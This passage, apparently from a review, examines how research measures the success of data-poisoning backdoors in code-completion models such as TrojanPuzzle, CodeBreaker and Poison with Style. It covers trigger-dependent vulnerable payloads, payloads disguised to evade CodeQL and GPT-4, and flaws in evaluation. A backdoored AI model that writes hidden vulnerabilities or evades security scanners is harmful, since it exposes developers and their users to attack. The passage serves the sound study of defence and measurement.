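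False alarms are harder to predict because Pan and colleagues measured whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. In the generated test set for path traversal, the original Qwen model wrote vulnerable code for 15.7% of Yapf-formatted prompts and 29.3% of unformatted ones, so a moderate difference between styles can occur without poisoning. A difference within a single pair of completions is even weaker evidence of poisoning. If a clean model writes vulnerable code 13% of the time regardless of style, and the two completions are independent, only the formatted one will be vulnerable in about 11% of pairs.

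The comparison also requires a way to recognise vulnerable code. A scanner that can do this already protects the developer, so the comparison mainly helps the company decide whether to stop using the model. If the scanner misses the flaw, a tester could still look for consistent structural differences between the two sets of completions.

A company that had found many bad completions could also train a classifier to recognise the prompts that cause them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested this idea on three text-trigger attacks, one based on writing style. Defenders with labelled examples comparable to the attacker's could identify triggered inputs almost as accurately as the poisoned models did.

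## How studies decide that a completion is vulnerable

*Poison with Style* used CodeQL to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Other researchers searched for the exact payload, read completions by hand, or compared recovered code with what the attacker had planted. These methods can classify the same code differently. The reported success rate also depends on whether a study counts prompts or completions, what sampling temperature it uses, and how often a clean model makes the same mistake.

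### Five completions, four verdicts

Suppose a model completes the Flask profile page in five different ways. The table shows which completions each kind of judge would count as vulnerable if it worked as intended:

| Completion | Search for the payload's text | Search plus manual check | CodeQL | Test with a script as the username |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payload, a direct call to Jinja | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
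| The payload in a function that can't run | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| The payload with autoescaping turned on | Yes | No | No | No |
| Different code that also leaves the name unescaped | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The payload, disguised to evade analyzers | Only if the search covers the disguise | Only if the search covers the disguise | No | Yes |

In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, Aghakhani and colleagues counted only the flaw they had planted. For SQL injection, a completion counted if it put extra quotation marks around `%s`, but not if it inserted a visitor's text straight into the query, which is just as dangerous. This is a sensible way to measure whether the poisoning worked, but it understates how much vulnerable code the model writes. A match can also be harmless, such as a call to `send_file` for a file that visitors can't choose.

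Yan, Wang and colleagues also checked whether CodeBreaker's payload would work. For the template payload alone, they read 10,800 completions by hand, 400 for each of three versions of the attack, after each of three training passes, at each of three temperatures. With the most heavily disguised version, 1,007 completions contained something from the payload, but 155 of these didn't work. In 77 of the 155, the model had only reused a word from the payload in unrelated code, and in 44 it hadn't finished the payload. Such checks can change a result completely, as they did for TrojanPuzzle's network payload, where most matches were broken code. Manual checks are slow, though, and a reader can overlook an error that would stop the program.

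In the CodeScan study, Yan and colleagues judged whole models instead of single completions. Human experts decided whether the code a scan recovered had the same vulnerability as the known payload. People can recognise the same flaw under different variable names, but an expert who knows the payload may too readily count ambiguous code as a match. An automatic similarity score would have been a poor substitute, because the wrong code that BAIT recovered for the network payload still averaged 0.76 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap on which identical texts score 1.

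### What CodeQL misses and wrongly flags

An analyzer can recognise flaws that the attacker didn't plant, but only if they match its rules. *Poison with Style* gives an example of improper input validation, in which a website sends visitors on to an address taken from a link:

```python
if "example.com" in url:                      # insecure
    return redirect(url)

host = urlparse(url).hostname
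if host and host.endswith(".example.com"):    # secure
    return redirect(url)
```

The first check accepts any address that contains the text `example.com`, including `https://attacker.net/example.com`. An attacker can therefore share a link that points to the trusted site but sends people somewhere else. The second check looks only at the host name.

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined a CodeQL rule for this mistake. The rule looks for certain ways of checking an address, such as `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure versions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and wrongly flagged a secure one.

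Analyzers can miss most of the vulnerable code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people found it in 73.84%. CodeQL therefore caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable samples.

Analyzers can also miss vulnerabilities when code is incomplete. CyberSecEval, a security benchmark from Meta, includes 1,916 samples that its own analyzer had flagged as vulnerable. When Peng and colleagues ran the analyzer on the samples as published, it flagged only 562, because many had syntax errors or lacked the code they depended on. *Poison with Style* reduces this risk by joining each completion to its prompt before running CodeQL.

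### Prompts, completions and what remains after scanning

One experiment can produce several success rates. Yan, Wang and colleagues tested the template payload with an added comment as the trigger, using 40 prompts and ten completions for each. These are the results after one training pass:

| Attack | Prompts with at least one payload | Completions with the payload | Completions left after scanning |
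|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 22 of 40 (55%) | 154 of 400 (38.5%) | 0 |
| COVERT | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 25 of 400 (6.3%) | 0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 0 |
| CodeBreaker, evading analyzers | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 178 of 400 (44.5%) | 178 |
| CodeBreaker, evading GPT-4 | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 185 of 400 (46.3%) | 185 |

SIMPLE's success rate is therefore 55%, 38.5% or zero, depending on how we measure success. The rate is 2.4 times COVERT's if we count prompts and 6.2 times COVERT's if we count completions. The first version of CodeBreaker affected more prompts than the second, but the second produced more payloads.

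The share of completions is the relevant figure for a developer who sees one suggestion. The last column matters most to a company that scans every suggestion, if its scanner is similar to those in the study.

Together, the first two figures also show how unevenly the attack works. If every completion had an independent 38.5% chance of containing SIMPLE's payload, about 99% of prompts would produce it at least once in ten tries, but only 55% did. The payload was therefore very likely after some prompts, appearing in at least seven of ten completions on average, and rare or absent after others.

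Measures that require only one of several completions to qualify can be misleading. Security benchmarks often use attack@k's counterpart, func-sec@k, which counts a task if *any* of k completions is both working and secure. A model that writes working code every time, half of it secure and half containing the payload, would score 99.9% on both measures with k = 10, so it would look almost perfectly secure by func-sec@k and thoroughly compromised by attack@k.

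### Choosing the best of three temperatures

Aghakhani and colleagues sampled completions at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 and reported the highest of the three success rates, as did Yan, Wang and colleagues. The best temperature for the attack depends on how likely the model is to produce the payload.

Suppose the model has only two options at the decisive point, the payload and a secure call. The payload's probability at temperature 1 then determines how often it appears at the lower setting:

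| Payload's probability at temperature 1 | One try at 0.2 | Ten tries at 0.2 | One try at 1 | Ten tries at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | nearly 100% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 13% | 30% | 97% |

A low temperature gives the best attack@1 when the payload is the most likely completion, and a high temperature gives the best attack@10 when it is the second most likely. A study that reports the highest rates can therefore combine results from different temperatures, while a developer's assistant normally uses only one.

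Picking the highest result also favors results that are high by chance. If the true rate were 50% at every temperature and the three measurements were independent, the highest result from 40 prompts would average about 57%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the three measurements used the same prompts.

Yan, Wang and colleagues also reported the highest rate for prompts without the trigger, which makes the attack look less stealthy. Peng and colleagues chose the best of four temperatures in their main comparison of ordinary models, which makes those models look more secure.

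*Poison with Style* used a temperature of zero, so the model always chose its most likely token. In the two-option example, the payload would then appear every time if its probability were 60% and never if it were 30%. These differences make it hard to rank attacks from different papers by success rate.

### Subtracting the clean model's rate

Some of the insecure code would have appeared without any attack. Before poisoning, the small CodeGen model wrote the path traversal payload within ten tries for 12.5% of Aghakhani and colleagues' test prompts. It wrote the SQL payload for 2.5% and the other two payloads for none, an average of 3.75%. Subtracting this baseline lowers the average attack@10 from 41.9% to 38.1% for SIMPLE and from 20.4% to 16.7% for TrojanPuzzle.

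The correction matters most for weak attacks. After ten training passes, TrojanPuzzle's attack@10 for path traversal was 17.5%, or seven of 40 prompts. The unpoisoned model had produced the payload for five. A difference of two prompts could easily be due to chance, whereas SIMPLE still affected 18 prompts at that point.

The unpoisoned model is also an imperfect comparison, because Aghakhani and colleagues tested it before any fine-tuning. Their clean training files used `send_file` more often than the safe alternative, so fine-tuning on those files alone might have raised the 12.5%. A better control would be the same model fine-tuned on the same files without the poison.

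*Poison with Style* counts an attack as successful whenever CodeQL flags the completion, so even an unpoisoned model has a nonzero success rate. For SQL injection in real scripts, the fixed trigger phrase had a success rate of 2.3%, compared with 3.0% to 4.2% for the original model, so there is no sign that this attack worked.

A second comparison runs the poisoned model on prompts without the trigger to show how closely the payload depends on the trigger. With a comment as the trigger, SIMPLE produced the template payload in 154 of 400 completions when the trigger was present and in three when it was absent. With an unrelated import line as the trigger, the figures were 149 and 78. The two attacks were about equally effective on triggered prompts, but the second would affect many more developers and be much easier to discover.

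### When one analyzer chooses the examples and scores the attack

*Poison with Style* used CodeQL to sort the generated training scripts into vulnerable and secure ones, to select secure scripts for the tests on real code, and to score the poisoned model's completions. It argues that using the same tool throughout avoids bias from switching tools. But this also makes the measurement circular, because the researchers trained the model to write code that CodeQL flags when the trigger is present and code that CodeQL passes when it is absent, then used CodeQL to measure how well the model did so.

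This can distort both results. If CodeQL wrongly flags a secure pattern, the model can learn to write that pattern, which would then be counted as a successful attack. On prompts without the trigger, the model may learn to write flaws that CodeQL misses, which would make it look safer than it is. CodeQL found fewer path traversal flaws in the poisoned model's code than in the original's on unformatted test prompts, but CodeQL alone can't show how much of that improvement was real.

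Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the analyzer. With Meta's CodeShield, none of the triggered completions that CodeQL flagged for input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting would have counted as successes.

SafeCoder's evaluation has a similar weakness, because its developers used CodeQL both to find many of the training examples and to measure the results. By that measure, SafeCoder made CodeLlama's code much more secure. Peng and colleagues instead ran programs from the base CodeLlama model and the SafeCoder version against functional and security tests. The share of programs that worked on the first attempt fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell only from 55% to 52%.

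The two comparisons used different tasks and different starting models, so circular scoring may not explain the whole discrepancy. Peng and colleagues suggest that SafeCoder may have taught the model to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. The gain that CodeQL measured did not appear under a different evaluation method.

CodeBreaker, by Yan, Wang and colleagues, selected its payloads because the analyzers missed them, so those analyzers would report a success rate of zero even if the attack always worked. A study of such payloads needs another way to identify vulnerable completions, such as searching for the known payload or testing what the program does.

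### Running the program and attacking it

Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, also called CWEval, around such tests. It has 119 programming tasks in five languages and covers 31 CWEs. Each task comes with functional tests, security tests, and at least two reference solutions. The insecure solution passes the functional tests but fails a security test, and the secure one passes all the tests. These results confirm that the tests can distinguish the two solutions and that a programmer can fix the flaw without breaking the program.

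The security tests run the program and check what it does. A time limit catches code that a malicious input can stall. For C programs, a tool reports reads outside the allotted memory as they happen. For SQL injection, the test checks whether the attack altered the data. A redirect test could supply `https://attacker.net/example.com` and check where the program sends the visitor. Because the results don't depend on how the code is worded, a disguised payload would fail the test too.

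*BaxBench* (2025) applies the same idea to complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. It first checks that each application works, then attacks it as an outsider would. Across the 11 models tested, these attacks succeeded against around half of the working applications. Even the flagship models of the time usually failed to write backends that were both correct and secure.

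Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval in their 2026 study of 32 models. Their results depend heavily on whether the insecure share is calculated from all answers or only from those that worked. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of all answers that worked but were insecure fell only slightly, from 31% to 28%. Among working answers, the insecure share fell from 45% to 30%, mostly because the share of answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%.

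These results also help researchers choose baselines for poisoning experiments. Nearly every model almost always allowed log injection, in which a visitor uses a line break to add a fake entry to a program's log. An attack that planted this flaw could hardly raise the rate, so the experiment would show little. A baseline measured in one programming language may also be useless for another. When models wrote code to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm.

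Tessa and colleagues tested hardened models and concluded that static analyzers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. That ratio compares code that an analyzer passed with code that was both secure and functional, so broken programs account for part of the difference. Their consensus score, which requires a program to pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests, can underestimate security. If CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o each wrongly rejected 10% of good programs independently, together they would reject 27%.

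### What attack tests miss

Some weaknesses have no quick exploit. A test can't break a weak 1,024-bit RSA key in a few seconds. Password-reset codes from a predictable random number generator can look as random as secure ones, and a password hash with too few iterations still accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one. A tester can check some of these properties directly, for example by measuring the key's length or by encrypting repeated data and looking for the repeated blocks that ECB mode produces, but has to think of each property in advance. An analyzer can detect such weaknesses more reliably, as long as the attacker hasn't hidden the insecure setting.

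A test also covers only the inputs it tries, so a program can pass and still be insecure. It may block one malicious filename and accept another, or disable certificate checks only when a particular setting is present.

Running the code can also be difficult. Researchers who study poisoning often make prompts by cutting off real files, which may need a database, a template or other parts of the original project to run. CWEval avoids this by using small tasks with as few outside libraries as possible. This makes it easy to run, but less suitable for payloads that depend on a framework such as Flask.

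### What a sound measurement would report

A sound study would fine-tune the same base model twice, once with the poisoned data and once without it. Both models would complete the same prompts, with and without the trigger, at a temperature fixed in advance. For each combination, the study would report how many completions contained the planted payload, how many had any vulnerability of that type, and how many ran. The payload count shows whether the attack worked, but the payload may replace a flaw that the clean model would have written anyway, so the study also needs the broader count to show whether the attack made developers less safe.

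A study should not rely only on the tool that selected the training examples to decide whether a completion is vulnerable. Researchers could run attack tests where an exploit exists and directly check properties such as key length. People could then review a random sample without knowing which model wrote each completion. If the study also reports how many payloads remain after scanning, it should name the scanner and state whether the attacker had tested payloads against it.

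Each rate also needs a margin of error. For SIMPLE's 22 successful prompts out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%. For the 154 payloads in 400 completions, the margin is at least 11 percentage points, because the completions came from only 40 prompts and the results varied greatly from prompt to prompt. It would be about 5 points if every completion were independent. Testing more prompts would improve the estimate more than drawing extra completions from the same ones.
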